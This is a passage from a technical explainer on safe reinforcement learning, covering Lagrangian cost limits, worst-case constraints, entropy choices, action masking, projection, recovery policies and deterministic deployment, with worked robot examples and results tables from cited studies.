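| 401–500 | 7.08 | 25.4% | 25 |

λ settles at about 7.10, where the robot meets its limit exactly. By then it has had about 177 more collisions than the limit allows. This number follows directly from the update rule. λ starts at zero and each update adds 4 times the latest excess, so λ always equals 4 times the total excess so far. It can't reach 7.10 unless the robot first exceeds the limit by that much in total.

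A larger step size makes λ rise faster but can make its value unstable. With a step size of 40, λ jumps to about 30 after the first 100 deliveries, and the robot almost always takes the corridor for the next 300. λ falls during those 300 deliveries, and the robot then goes back to taking the shortcut on more than 99% of deliveries. Starting λ at 7.10 would avoid the overshoot, but the designer would have to know that value before training.

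Real agents have further delays. The safety critic must be trained on some collisions before it can predict them, and the actor needs many updates to respond to a new λ. SAC-Lagrangian also updates λ from the safety critic's estimates, so λ rises too slowly if the critic underestimates the cost.

### When the entropy target and the cost limit conflict

The two learned weights can have opposing effects. The λ that the delivery robot needs to meet its limit depends on the temperature α: λ = 6 + α log 3. If α rises from 1 to 2 because the policy has become too predictable, the robot starts taking the shortcut on 37% of deliveries instead of 25%, and it exceeds its limit until λ rises to 6 + 2 log 3.

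Some entropy targets and cost limits can't both be met. A robot that takes the shortcut on 25% of deliveries, the most the cost limit allows, has an entropy of 0.56 nats. If the designer sets a target of 0.6 nats, the robot has to take the shortcut on at least 29% of deliveries, which exceeds the limit. Between 25% and 29%, the entropy is too low and the cost is too high, so α and λ both keep rising. The policy ends up somewhere in this range and meets neither target, while the reward has less and less influence as the two weights grow.

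For safety-critical tasks, Yang and colleagues recommend a low entropy target or none at all. They still want the agent to explore early in training, but it should then be able to settle on a nearly deterministic policy.

### A robot that learned to walk with few resets

Ha and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian on a real robot, the Minitaur, which has four legs, eight motors and a weight of about 7 kg. Their safety signal was the robot's margin before it tilted too far:

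f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|).

The constraint requires the expected value of f to be at least zero. λ responds to the average of f over stored states, so moments with 10 degrees to spare can offset moments when the robot is 10 degrees over the limit. The constraint therefore discourages falls but doesn't rule them out.

On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three training runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. In earlier work by Haarnoja and colleagues, training a single walking policy took two hours and a person had to intervene hundreds of times.

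The cost limit can explain only part of this improvement. Ha and colleagues also added a scheduler, which chose at the start of each episode whether the robot would practise walking forwards or backwards, whichever would take it towards the centre of the training area. In simulation, the scheduler cut the number of times the robot left the area by 90% to 95%. After a fall, a hand-designed controller took more than 12 seconds to stand the robot up but needed no human help, so a run with no manual resets could still include many falls.

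The effect of the constraint is clearer in simulation, where Ha and colleagues compared several versions with five runs each. The simulated robot fell about 40 times before learning to walk with SAC-Lagrangian, and over 100 times with SAC without any safety term. SAC with a well-chosen fixed penalty led to even fewer falls than SAC-Lagrangian, but a penalty 100 times larger led to a much lower reward. Finding a good fixed penalty on a real robot would take several training runs, each with its own falls, so it is reasonable to accept a few more falls with SAC-Lagrangian, which finds the penalty by itself.

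The robot also learned to walk on a foam mattress in 5.5 hours and on rubber doormats in 4.5 hours. These runs needed 20 to 30 manual resets, which Ha and colleagues attribute largely to the smaller training areas. They filtered fast changes out of the motor commands because SAC's jerky exploration wears out the motors.

### Limiting the worst episodes

An agent can meet a limit on average cost and still exceed it in most episodes. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent acts twice, and each time it can stay put or move, which earns 1 and costs 1. The limit is 1.95. An agent that moves 90% of the time has an expected cost of 1.8, but its actual cost is 2 in 81% of episodes.

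WCSAC therefore limits the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. The designer chooses what share of episodes counts as the worst. The safety critic learns the mean and variance of future cost, which WCSAC assumes is normally distributed. The average of the worst half is then 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the average of the worst 10% is 1.75 above it. The average for the chosen share replaces Q_c in the updates of the actor and λ.

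Yang and colleagues tested the finished policies on a simulated task in which a simple robot had to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. The cost limit was 15. They trained each algorithm three times and ran 100 test episodes for each training run.

| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
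| WCSAC, limit on the worst 90% | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, limit on the worst 50% | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, limit on the worst 10% | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on average, but almost all of its cost came from a tenth of its episodes, and those were much worse than the worst episodes of unconstrained SAC. Only the most cautious version of WCSAC kept the cost of its worst 10% of episodes below 15, and it had the lowest return.

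The focus on bad episodes can't explain all of the difference. Limiting the average cost of the worst 90% of episodes is nearly the same as limiting the overall average, since the two differ by only 0.2 standard deviations. That version should therefore have behaved much like SAC-Lagrangian, but its average cost was less than a third as high and its return was double. With only three runs, chance could explain some of this.

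WCSAC also relies on its critic's cost estimates. If the critic underestimates the worst costs early in training, λ stays too low. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) instead updates λ from the worst of the agent's recent episodes. Its algorithm, SL-SAC, still uses a safety critic in the actor's update, but this critic learns the whole distribution of costs without assuming that it is normal. SL-SAC also trains several reward critics and adds noise to their updates to keep them from all making the same errors.

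Keswani and colleagues compared SL-SAC with other off-policy algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. On average, SL-SAC stayed within the limit on all ten tasks, a newer version of WCSAC on nine and SAC-Lagrangian on six. On four tasks, SL-SAC had the highest return of the algorithms that stayed within the limit. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian both exceeded the limit on all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so results evidently depend a lot on the tasks and the implementation.

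These costs come from tests with deterministic actions, so they don't measure how safely the agents explored. SL-SAC also still adjusts λ in response to past episodes. None of the algorithms met the much stricter limit of 0.1 per episode in a driving simulator, which Keswani and colleagues attribute to the unpredictable traffic.

### A penalty that acts at once

Another way to avoid the delay is to remove λ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, make the penalty depend directly on how far the predicted cost exceeds the limit. Their algorithm, CSAC-LB, adapts the log barrier, a function that grows without limit as a quantity approaches its permitted maximum. The ordinary log barrier is undefined beyond the maximum, which is a problem for an untrained agent that starts out there. CSAC-LB therefore replaces the steepest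 part of the curve with a straight line. Let e be the amount by which Q_c exceeds d, or zero if it doesn't. With the setting used in the experiments, the penalty is

- −½ log(1 − e) if e is at most 0.75
- 2e − 0.81 if e is larger.

This works like a multiplier that jumps from 0 to 0.5 as soon as the critic predicts a cost above the limit, and rises to 2 as the excess grows. Zhang and colleagues describe the barrier's penalty as growing exponentially, but the smoothed version grows only linearly, and its slope never exceeds 2. For the delivery robot, the shortcut has an excess of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.69, which is far too little to outweigh 6 units of extra reward. At a temperature of 1, the robot would take the shortcut 99.5% of the time for as long as it trained. In SAC-Lagrangian, λ would rise slowly but keep rising until the robot changed its behaviour. CSAC-LB applies its penalty immediately,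 but the designer has to match the scale of that penalty to the rewards, and Zhang and colleagues leave automatic adjustment to future work.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SAC-Lagrangian learned a good policy on a Safety Gym navigation task but got worse later in training, while CSAC-LB kept its performance. Unsafe steps were so much rarer than safe ones that SAC-Lagrangian's λ fell close to zero in many runs, and the agent risked ignoring the constraint. In a second task, a simulated four-legged robot had to use little energy while keeping its speed within 20% of a target. CSAC-LB was the only algorithm that learned this at both target speeds, while SAC-Lagrangian learned to stand still. When the researchers transferred the policies to a real robot, only the CSAC-LB policy could walk.

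They used the same settings for every algorithm, which may have suited some better than others. They also did not try to prevent violations during training. They wanted the agent to explore close to the limit, because the best policy often lies there.

### Can a different entropy exclude bad actions?

Kim, Heo and Oh, in *SafeTAC*, object to the entropy term itself. The best policy under Shannon entropy gives every action some probability, including actions that lead to irreversible harm, so they consider Shannon entropy unsuited to safe reinforcement learning. They use Tsallis entropy instead:

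S_q(π) = (1 − Σₐ π(a|s)^q) / (q − 1),

where q is a number above 1 that the designer chooses. As q approaches 1, Tsallis entropy approaches Shannon entropy.

With Shannon entropy, giving an unused action a small enough probability always adds more in entropy bonus than it loses in reward, however bad the action is. Tsallis entropy rises only at a limited rate when the policy starts to use a new action, so if the action is bad enough, the lost reward outweighs the entropy bonus.

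In the choice between actions worth 1, 0.9 and −5, at a temperature of 1, the bad action has a probability of 0.13% under Shannon entropy. Under Tsallis entropy with q = 2, its probability is exactly zero, and the choice between the two good actions hardly changes. The policy then excludes the bad action whenever its value is more than about 1.05 below the best one. The gap has to be about 2.7 when q is 1.4, and about 5.3 when q is 1.2.

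This helps only if the critic already rates the action as bad. If the critic wrongly rates the third action at 0.8, the policy with q = 2 takes it 28% of the time. If the critic wrongly rates a good action at −5, the agent never tries it again, and so may never correct the estimate.

The policy SafeTAC uses in practice can't exclude any action between the limits, because it is a squashed mixture of Gaussians, which gives all of them positive probability density. Only the ideal policy can assign an action exactly zero.

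Kim and colleagues ran SafeTAC with three values of q, including q = 1, which is Shannon entropy, so their claim can be tested with everything else unchanged. The table shows the total number of times, in thousands, that the agents entered danger zones during training, averaged over five runs. TRC is an on-policy algorithm that also limits the worst cases but has no entropy term.

| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo | Jackal |
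|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTAC, q = 1 (Shannon) | 119 | 59 | 35 | 385 |
| SafeTAC, q = 1.2 | 116 | 61 | 30 | 223 |
| SafeTAC, q = 1.4 | 131 | 80 | 25 | 247 |
| TRC (no entropy term) | 83 | 65 | 45 | 201 |
| WCSAC (Shannon) | 77 | 33 | 10 | 96 |

Tsallis entropy made no clear improvement on Point or Car. It reduced violations by up to 29% on Doggo and 42% on Jackal, a simulated wheeled robot, but these reductions came at different values of q. WCSAC, which uses Shannon entropy, had the fewest violations on all four tasks, though it earned lower scores than SafeTAC and learned nothing useful on Point. So Tsallis entropy may help on some tasks, but the results don't support the claim that Shannon entropy is unsuited to safe learning. How an algorithm handles cost seems to matter more than which entropy it uses.

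The shape of the policy mattered too. On Point with q = 1.2, replacing the single Gaussian with five reduced violations from 116,000 to 83,000 and raised the score. This fits the earlier observation that a single Gaussian can't leave a gap around a dangerous action. Also on Point, Kim and colleagues replaced SafeTAC's method of enforcing the cost limit with a learned multiplier like SAC-Lagrangian's. Violations stayed at about 118,000, but the score fell to roughly zero.

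### Exploring many states within a cost limit

SAC-Lagrangian rewards varied actions, but these don't always lead an agent to new states. Yang and Spaan studied agents that have no task yet and should explore as widely as they safely can. Their algorithm, CEM, maximises the entropy of the states that the agent visits while keeping the expected cost under a limit. CEM estimates this entropy by measuring how far each visited state is from its nearest neighbours, since these distances are larger when the states are more spread out. It also learns a multiplier, updating it from the real, undiscounted costs of each batch of episodes.

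They compared CEM with SAC-Lagrangian on five simulated tasks, with ten runs each. Since there was no reward, SAC-Lagrangian only maximised the entropy of its actions within the cost limit. It became safe, but on three tasks it explored little better than it had at the start. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states helped somewhat, but not enough on those three tasks. MEPOL, an algorithm that maximises state entropy with no cost limit, explored very widely and broke the limit. Only CEM ended up exploring widely and meeting the limit.

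Yang and Spaan then used the trained exploration policies to guide new agents learning a task. Agents guided by MEPOL's policy soon earned high rewards but were no safer than agents that started from scratch. SAC-Lagrangian's cautious policy kept new agents safe, but they earned less than agents without a guide. Agents guided by CEM's policy learned quickly and stayed safe. However, CEM's policy had to be trained first, and that training was still dangerous because the policy did not meet the cost limit until partway through.

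### Which policy do the convergence theorems cover?

If λ were fixed, the convergence results for entropy-regularised actor-critics would also cover SAC-Lagrangian, under the same strong assumptions, because the problem would be an ordinary one with reward r − λc. But λ changes along with the policy, and each can keep changing in response to the other without converging.

Without entropy, the delivery robot always takes the shortcut when λ is below 6 and the corridor when λ is above 6. So λ keeps moving back and forth across 6, and the robot keeps switching routes. Over a long run it takes the shortcut on about 25% of deliveries, which is the right average, but each individual policy either breaks the limit or is too cautious. With some entropy in the objective, the probability of taking the shortcut changes smoothly with λ, and the robot can settle on 25%, provided that λ moves in small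 enough steps. Entropy can therefore make it easier to meet a cost limit with one fixed policy.

Many theorems about constrained problems guarantee only that the average over all the policies from training is nearly optimal and nearly within the limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* points out that violations in some iterations can be offset by caution in others, and that averaging the parameters of several neural networks doesn't produce a network with the average behaviour. The paper instead proves a guarantee for the last iterate, the policy the algorithm ends with. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, this policy gets within ε of the best entropy that the constraint allows, and its expected violation is at most ε.

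The theorem concerns the entropy of the states and actions that the agent visits, which is different from the entropy in SAC. The algorithm also subtracts a fixed weight β times the square of the violation, instead of using a multiplier. This penalty is tiny when the violation is very small. If the objective rises by k for each unit of extra cost, the best policy exceeds the limit by about k/(2β), which shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero.

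Yang and Spaan prove that CEM's multiplier, λ, converges to within a distance proportional to √ε of its best value if each policy update falls short of the ideal one by at most ε. The proof holds only if the objective is strongly convex, which may require an extra regularising term.

Neither result limits the total cost of training. In the delivery robot's five batches, λ also converges, but before it does the robot has 177 more collisions than the limit allows.

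## Can exploration stay random and still be confined to safe actions?

A learned penalty makes an agent sample dangerous actions less often, but only after some of them have done harm. A safeguard can intervene before an action is executed. The actor samples an action from its random policy as usual, and the safeguard removes or alters the action if it is dangerous. Exploration can then stay random within the actions that the safeguard allows. The level of protection depends on how accurately the safeguard can identify safe actions, and correcting actions also changes what the agent learns from its experience.

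### Masking and truncation

If the designer knows the safe actions in every state, the program can give all the others a probability of zero. For a list of actions, it sets the logits of the unsafe ones to minus infinity before applying the softmax. For continuous actions, it cuts the distribution off at the edge of the safe range and scales up the rest:

π_safe(a|s) = π(a|s) / P(s) if a is safe, and 0 otherwise,

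where P(s) is the probability that an action drawn from π in state s is safe.

The agent then never executes an action outside the allowed set, however random or badly trained its policy is. If the set contains only viable actions, nothing unsafe happens at any step of training. However, this guarantee requires a lot of prior knowledge. A gripper's force limit is easy to write down, but for a car the designer has to work out which speeds let it stop in time at each distance from a wall.

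The actor's update must use log π_safe, which includes the term −log P(s). Without this term, the gradients no longer average to zero over the sampled actions, so subtracting V(s) from the return biases the update instead of only reducing its noise. P(s) is easy to calculate when each joint has its own limits, but much harder when the limits depend on several joints.

Truncation also lowers the policy's maximum entropy. Cutting the gripper's range from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.2], so that it can't crack a glass, lowers the maximum from log 2 (0.69 nats) to log 1.2 (0.18 nats). The policy can still meet SAC's usual target of −1 nat, since a uniform distribution over an interval only 0.37 wide has that entropy.

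If the safe band were only 0.2 wide in every state, the maximum entropy would be −1.61 nats and the policy could never meet the target. SAC's automatic tuning would keep raising the temperature, and the policy would approach a uniform distribution over the safe band, regardless of the rewards. The agent would stay safe but stop learning its task. A designer who truncates the policy should therefore choose an entropy target that the policy can reach within the safe ranges.

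### Projection to the nearest safe action

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one and leaves safe actions alone. Clipping at a motor's limits is the simplest example. In general, the program solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖ã − a‖² over all actions ã that are safe in state s,

where a is the proposed action and the solution ã is the one that the agent executes.

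*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the system and a bound on the disturbances to decide what is safe. For the balancing and energy tasks, it first calculates a set of states within which some controller can keep the system forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in that set. As long as the model and the bound are right and the system starts inside the set, the agent never breaks the constraint during or after training.

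The safe actions must also form a convex set, so that every action has exactly one nearest safe action. The car heading for a tree has two separate safe ranges, to the left and to the right, so the designer would have to choose one.

Dalal and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), needed less prior knowledge. They used earlier data to learn how actions change a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall. Their model is linear in the action, so the projection has a simple formula. If the model is wrong, the agent may still take an unsafe action.

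### What the entropy of a projected policy measures

With truncation, the policy's entropy is the entropy of the actions the agent executes, but the two differ with projection because many proposed actions lead to the same executed one.

Suppose all safe gripper commands are equally good. The best maximum-entropy policy then proposes commands uniformly between −1 and 1, and projection turns the 40% of proposals above 0.2 into exactly 0.2, the edge of the unsafe range. A truncated policy would spread its commands evenly over the safe range. If the designer has set the limit slightly too high and the glass cracks at 0.19, the projected policy cracks it on about 40% of steps and the truncated one on 0.8%.

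An entropy target can become meaningless in the same way. A Gaussian policy with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.089 meets SAC's target of −1 nat, yet almost every command that reaches the gripper is 0.2. SAC corrects the density for squashing, but no similar correction is possible here, because a single command with positive probability has no finite density.

Projection can also remove the incentive to keep away from danger. At the fenced cliff, a maximum-entropy agent with a mask stays away from the edge because it has fewer moves there. If the program instead replaces forbidden moves with safe ones, the agent can propose all four moves at the edge and earn as large an entropy bonus as anywhere else. These effects follow from the objective, but it is an open question how much they matter in trained agents.

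### In the environment or in the policy?

Markgraf and colleagues use the term "action aliasing" for mapping many unsafe actions to one safe action. They compare two ways of building a projection into an actor-critic algorithm, and both lose information.

When the safeguard is part of the environment, the algorithm learns from the proposed action, as if no projection existed. Proposals of 0.3 and 0.6 both make the gripper execute 0.2, so they have the same value, and a perfect critic is flat above 0.2. A deterministic actor that proposes 0.6 and follows the critic's slope therefore gets no signal to change its proposal, even if 0 would be much better.

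**A safeguard in the policy.** The projection becomes the actor's last layer, and the critic learns only about executed actions. Updating the actor requires differentiating through the projection. When the proposed action exceeds 0.2, the projection's output is constant, so its derivative is zero and the actor again gets no gradient. If the action has two dimensions and only the first exceeds its limit, the actor can still improve the second. At a corner of the safe set, the gradient can be zero in both dimensions.

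Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both cases. In practice, the two cases differ for deterministic actors because the derivative of the projection is always zero in the affected directions, whereas a neural-network critic is never perfectly flat. The critic's errors may leave enough slope for the actor to escape.

Random policies can learn from their samples instead of the critic's slope. A Gaussian policy with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.089 almost never proposes anything below 0.2, so it is as stuck as a deterministic one. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 9% of its proposals are below 0.2, and the agent can find out that they earn more. More randomness helps here if the safeguard is reliable. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for random policies whose advantages come from a learned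 V(s), as in the basic on-policy algorithm A2C. Their theory does not cover PPO or SAC.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of the correction:

w‖a − ã‖².

With w = 1, a proposal of 0.6 that the safeguard corrects to 0.2 incurs a penalty of 0.16, so training favours proposals closer to the safe range. Some researchers instead add the penalty directly to the actor's loss when the safeguard is part of the policy. This can move proposals only to the edge of the safe set, where the penalty falls to zero. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that predicts all future penalties. This critic can guide the actor further inside the set.

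The experiments ran TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3 and no remedy, putting the safeguard in the environment gave clearly higher returns on three tasks, while several runs with the safeguard in the policy failed to converge. With the better of the two remedies, the safeguard in the policy did at least as well as the safeguard in the environment with a penalty, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computation.

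With A2C, the penalty helped a lot on the two balancing tasks and a little on energy management. It slightly hurt performance on steering around obstacles, where the best route runs close to them. The main comparison shows each remedy at the best of four values of w, so it makes them look easier to use than they are. On the pendulum, a large w made the environment version considerably worse.

### Guardian

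Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, combine projection with a maximum-entropy agent that learns from both recorded data and its own experience. A rule supplied from outside labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. The agent then works as follows:

1. The learner samples an action from an unrestricted random policy.
2. The Guardian replaces the action with the nearest safe one if the rule forbids it.
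3. The program stores the action that the agent executed, rather than the proposed one.
4. The critic's target for the next state averages only over safe actions, with their probabilities scaled up to add to one.

Step 4 excludes actions that the agent will never execute from the critic's target. If the policy gives a forbidden action a probability of 50% and the critic values it at 10, while the only safe action is worth 2, an ordinary target would use the average of 6, but the guarded target uses 2. The actor's update still includes forbidden actions, though, and the critic has to extrapolate their values unless they appear in the recorded data.

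Cai and colleagues tested the method on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of interaction each. Its mean score was 3.02 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. RLPD, the algorithm it extends, had a mean of 2.07. EfficientZero V2, the best competitor, had a mean of 2.69 and almost the same median (1.23 against 1.25), although it learned without recorded data.

In an ablation, removing the Guardian lowered the score on all six games. On Qbert, it fell from 17,464 to 13,867. Scores on Qbert (13,478) and Breakout were slightly lower still when the Guardian was kept but step 4 was removed. So a safeguard can hurt learning if the critic's targets don't account for it.

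The evidence about safety is weaker. In a test after training on the game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. An agent with a correct rule and an active Guardian should never violate the rule, so this test can't have measured the guarantee the method is supposed to give during training. The high scores also don't show that a robot could use the method, because somebody would first have to write the rule.

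The theory also has problems. The printed formula for the critic's target subtracts the entropy that the objective adds. The convergence proof covers a critic that uses the best safe action, whereas the algorithm averages over a random policy. Some of this may be careless editing, since two figures in the preprint still have placeholder captions, but these problems are a reason to wait for an independent replication.

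### Lyapunov constraints for a limit on total cost

A mask or a projection needs a verdict on each action, but a CMDP limits only the total cost. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, use a Lyapunov function to turn that limit into a separate limit in each state. The function L(s) acts as an allowance for future cost. It has to meet two conditions:

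L(s₀) ≤ d and c(s) + γE[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) in every state,

where s₀ is the starting state and the average is over the agent's actions and the resulting next states. Applying the second condition repeatedly gives

L(s₀) ≥ E[c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …].

The right-hand side is the expected total cost, so a policy that stays within its allowance in every state also stays within d overall.

To find such a function, the designer needs a baseline policy that already meets the limit. In their practical version, Chow and colleagues let a new policy raise the predicted future cost in each state by at most

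ε = (1 − γ)(d − J_c),

where J_c is the baseline's expected cost. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 2.5 and a baseline cost of 1.5, ε is 0.01. An extra 0.01 at every step adds up to 1 after discounting, which is exactly the room that was left. If the baseline already uses up the whole limit, the agent can choose only actions that the critic predicts will cost no more than the baseline's.

The program can enforce this by projection. Suppose the predicted cost rises by 0.5 per unit of action and the actor proposes an action 0.4 above the baseline's. That would add 0.2 to the cost, so the projection moves the action back to 0.02 above the baseline's, where it adds 0.01. The program can instead project the policy's parameters, and CPO without its line search is a special case of this approach.

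After each update, the new policy becomes the next baseline, so every policy during training meets the limit, including the first. This is an advantage over SAC-Lagrangian, which starts with no penalty. But the guarantee holds only if the critics and the linear approximations are exact, and it covers only the expected total cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) train a baseline policy, or guide, in a controlled environment where violations do no harm. The guide receives a cost signal but no task reward. It maximises the entropy of its actions within the cost limit and also receives a reward for the distance it moves at each step, because a policy can have high entropy and still explore very little.

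On the real task, the guide collects the first data, and a new policy, the student, learns to imitate the guide while maximising the reward. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the student imitates the guide, so the guide's influence fades as the student becomes safe. This method almost completely prevented violations of the cost limit on the real tasks. It works only if the controlled environment contains everything that matters for safety on the real task.

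### Rejecting actions with a safety critic

If nobody can write down the safe actions in advance, the agent has to learn to recognise them. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj et al., 2020) uses a safety critic to reject actions. The agent samples an action and draws another if the critic's predicted probability of failure is above a threshold. The accepted actions follow the original distribution restricted to the region that the critic approves, so rejection truncates the distribution at a learned boundary. If the critic approves 5% of the policy's draws, the agent needs 20 draws per step on average, as well as a fallback for when it finds no acceptable action.

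This kind of critic can make failure less likely but can't rule it out, and it needs some examples of failure to learn from. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train it to overestimate risk, because allowing a fatal action is usually worse than blocking a safe one.

Too much caution is also a problem, because the agent never gets the data that would correct it. If the critic wrongly rejects every gripper command above −0.3, the agent never tries the command of 0 that would hold the glass firmly. The highest possible entropy falls to log 0.7, or −0.36 nats, and raising the temperature cannot make the agent try the rejected commands.

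### Recovery policies and legged robots

The program can hand control to a separate recovery policy until the danger has passed, instead of drawing another action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021) uses a safety critic to decide when to switch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the critic with hand-set limits and an approximate model of the robot's motion.

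Their recovery policy takes over when the robot's height, tilt, sideways speed or rolling speed passes a limit. For a simulated four-legged robot weighing 24 kg, the tilt limit was about 15 degrees. The program then simulates what the learner would do next, and hands control back once the model predicts that the learner would stay within the limits for a set time. The learner loses one unit of reward for each step under the recovery policy, so it gradually learns to avoid triggering it.

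The table shows results from a simulated task in which the robot learns to walk with its left and right feet close together. The numbers are averages over repeated runs.

| Safeguard | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, no look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1517 |
| Limits, 0.16 seconds of look-ahead | 335 | 116,155 | 1575 |
| Limits, 0.32 seconds of look-ahead | 204 | 194,198 | 1433 |
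| Strictest limits, 0.16 seconds of look-ahead | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

A longer look-ahead prevented falls with little loss of reward. Tightening the limits prevented fewer falls and cut the reward by more than half. Recovery RL intervened about four times as often as the version with 0.16 seconds of look-ahead and still had more falls, so it evidently intervened in the wrong places. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its critic's pre-training on a policy that tried to cause as many failures as possible. The critic learned how dangerous a state would be for that policy, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be for the learner.

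The same problem appeared on a real 12.7 kg robot. During the first 4,000 steps of learning the narrow walk, the robot did not fall with either method. The recovery policy was in control for 6.8% of steps with Yang and colleagues' method and 75.6% with Recovery RL. While it is in control, the learner's proposed actions have no effect, which is the most extreme form of action aliasing. The learner's own actions therefore moved the robot on about 3,700 steps with Yang and colleagues' method and fewer than 1,000 with Recovery RL.

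In the full training runs, the robot learned a more efficient gait in 45 minutes and the narrow walk in 29, without falling. The final gait used 34% less energy than the robot's standard one, and the narrow walk brought its feet 41% closer together. The robot fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. In that task, the recovery policy was still in control for 67.5% of steps at the end, down from 82.5%.

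These results were impressive for 2022, but they depended on a lot of prior engineering. The learner adjusted only the timing of the steps and the placement of the feet, and a conventional controller calculated the motor forces, so random exploration was much less dangerous than random motor commands would have been. The recovery policy on the real robot was also a conventional controller. The researchers had tuned it in simulation and had adjusted the limits on the robot itself before training began. For the balancing task, the learner started from a policy trained in simulation.

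The method doesn't guarantee that the robot won't fall. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about how model errors affect task performance, but the theorem doesn't bound the number of falls. They also acknowledge that the recovery policy sometimes fails to save the robot.

### Scaling actions down near danger

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, require neither a model nor a recovery policy. A second network, the regulator, multiplies each dimension of the proposed action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. It learns these factors by minimising

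b Q_c(s, ρa) − k log ρ,

where Q_c is a safety critic, and b and k are weights that the designer chooses. The first term favours smaller actions when large ones are costly, and the second keeps the regulator from shrinking every action to nothing. If the predicted cost rises by m for each unit of ρ, the best factor is k/(bm), or 1 if that is smaller. With the weights that worked best in their tests, b = 10 and k = 0.0015, the regulator halves an action when m is 0.0003. It therefore reacts to even a very small predicted cost.

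Scaling keeps more information than projection. With a fixed factor of 0.5, proposals of 0.3 and 0.6 become 0.15 and 0.3, so the critic can still tell them apart. The entropy of the executed action is the entropy of the proposed one plus log ρ, so halving an action lowers it by 0.69 nats per dimension. The actor's gradient shrinks by the same factor ρ but doesn't disappear. (In the real algorithm ρ also depends on the proposed action, so these relations are only approximate.)

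The method assumes that smaller actions are safer. This is reasonable for a gripper or an overheating motor, but wrong for a car that has to brake hard or a quadrotor that needs thrust to stay in the air. Dawood and colleagues mainly tested the method on walking and swimming robots with a speed limit, which fits this assumption well. They name more general constraints as future work.

Their headline result is a cost over training up to 126 times lower than that of earlier methods. That figure comes from comparing the TD3 version with a constrained PPO agent on Walker2d, averaged over three runs. The TD3 version's cost was about 3 times lower than that of the best alternative on the same task. The SAC version's cost was about twice that alternative's, though its return was nearly three times as high.

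The regulator can't guarantee safety at any point in training, because the safety critic starts untrained and ρ never reaches zero. In a test of robustness to noise, the run without added noise had a total cost of 6 after 100,000 steps, 199 after 500,000 and 412 after a million.

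## What happens to safety when the randomness is switched off after training?

The safeguards and cost limits discussed so far apply while an agent samples its actions from a random policy. Once training ends, engineers often deploy a deterministic version of the policy, which always takes the mean action or the most probable one. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, describe this as common practice and cite popular software libraries and benchmarks that do it. They explain that random controllers often don't meet the reliability, safety and traceability requirements of self-driving cars and industrial plants.

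The deterministic version is a different policy. It takes different actions and visits different states, so its expected cost has to be measured separately. Removing the noise can lower the cost. For example, the gripper that aims at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.089 exceeds its force limit on 1.2% of steps while it samples, but never once the noise is removed. However, removing the noise can also push a policy that met its cost limit over that limit.

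### Limits that only a random policy can use in full

Suppose an agent makes a single decision. A risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. If the limit on expected cost is 0.6, the best policy takes the risky action 60% of the time and earns 0.6 on average. If the randomness is switched off after training, the deployed agent always takes the policy's most probable action, which is the risky one, so its expected cost rises to 1 and exceeds the limit.

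With a limit of 0.4, the best policy takes the risk 40% of the time. Its most likely action (the mode) is the safe one, so a deployed agent that always takes the mode meets the limit but gets no reward. Tightening the limit from 0.51 to 0.49 hardly changes the random policy, but it switches the mode from the risky action to the safe one.

SAC-Lagrangian does not correct this, because it adjusts λ according to the cost of the sampled policy and stops raising it once that cost meets the limit. With a limit of 0.6 and a temperature of 1, λ settles at about 0.59, where the risky action is still worth more than the safe one after the penalty. The mode would become safe if λ rose above 1, consistent with Massiani and colleagues' theorem that a large enough penalty makes the mode safe.

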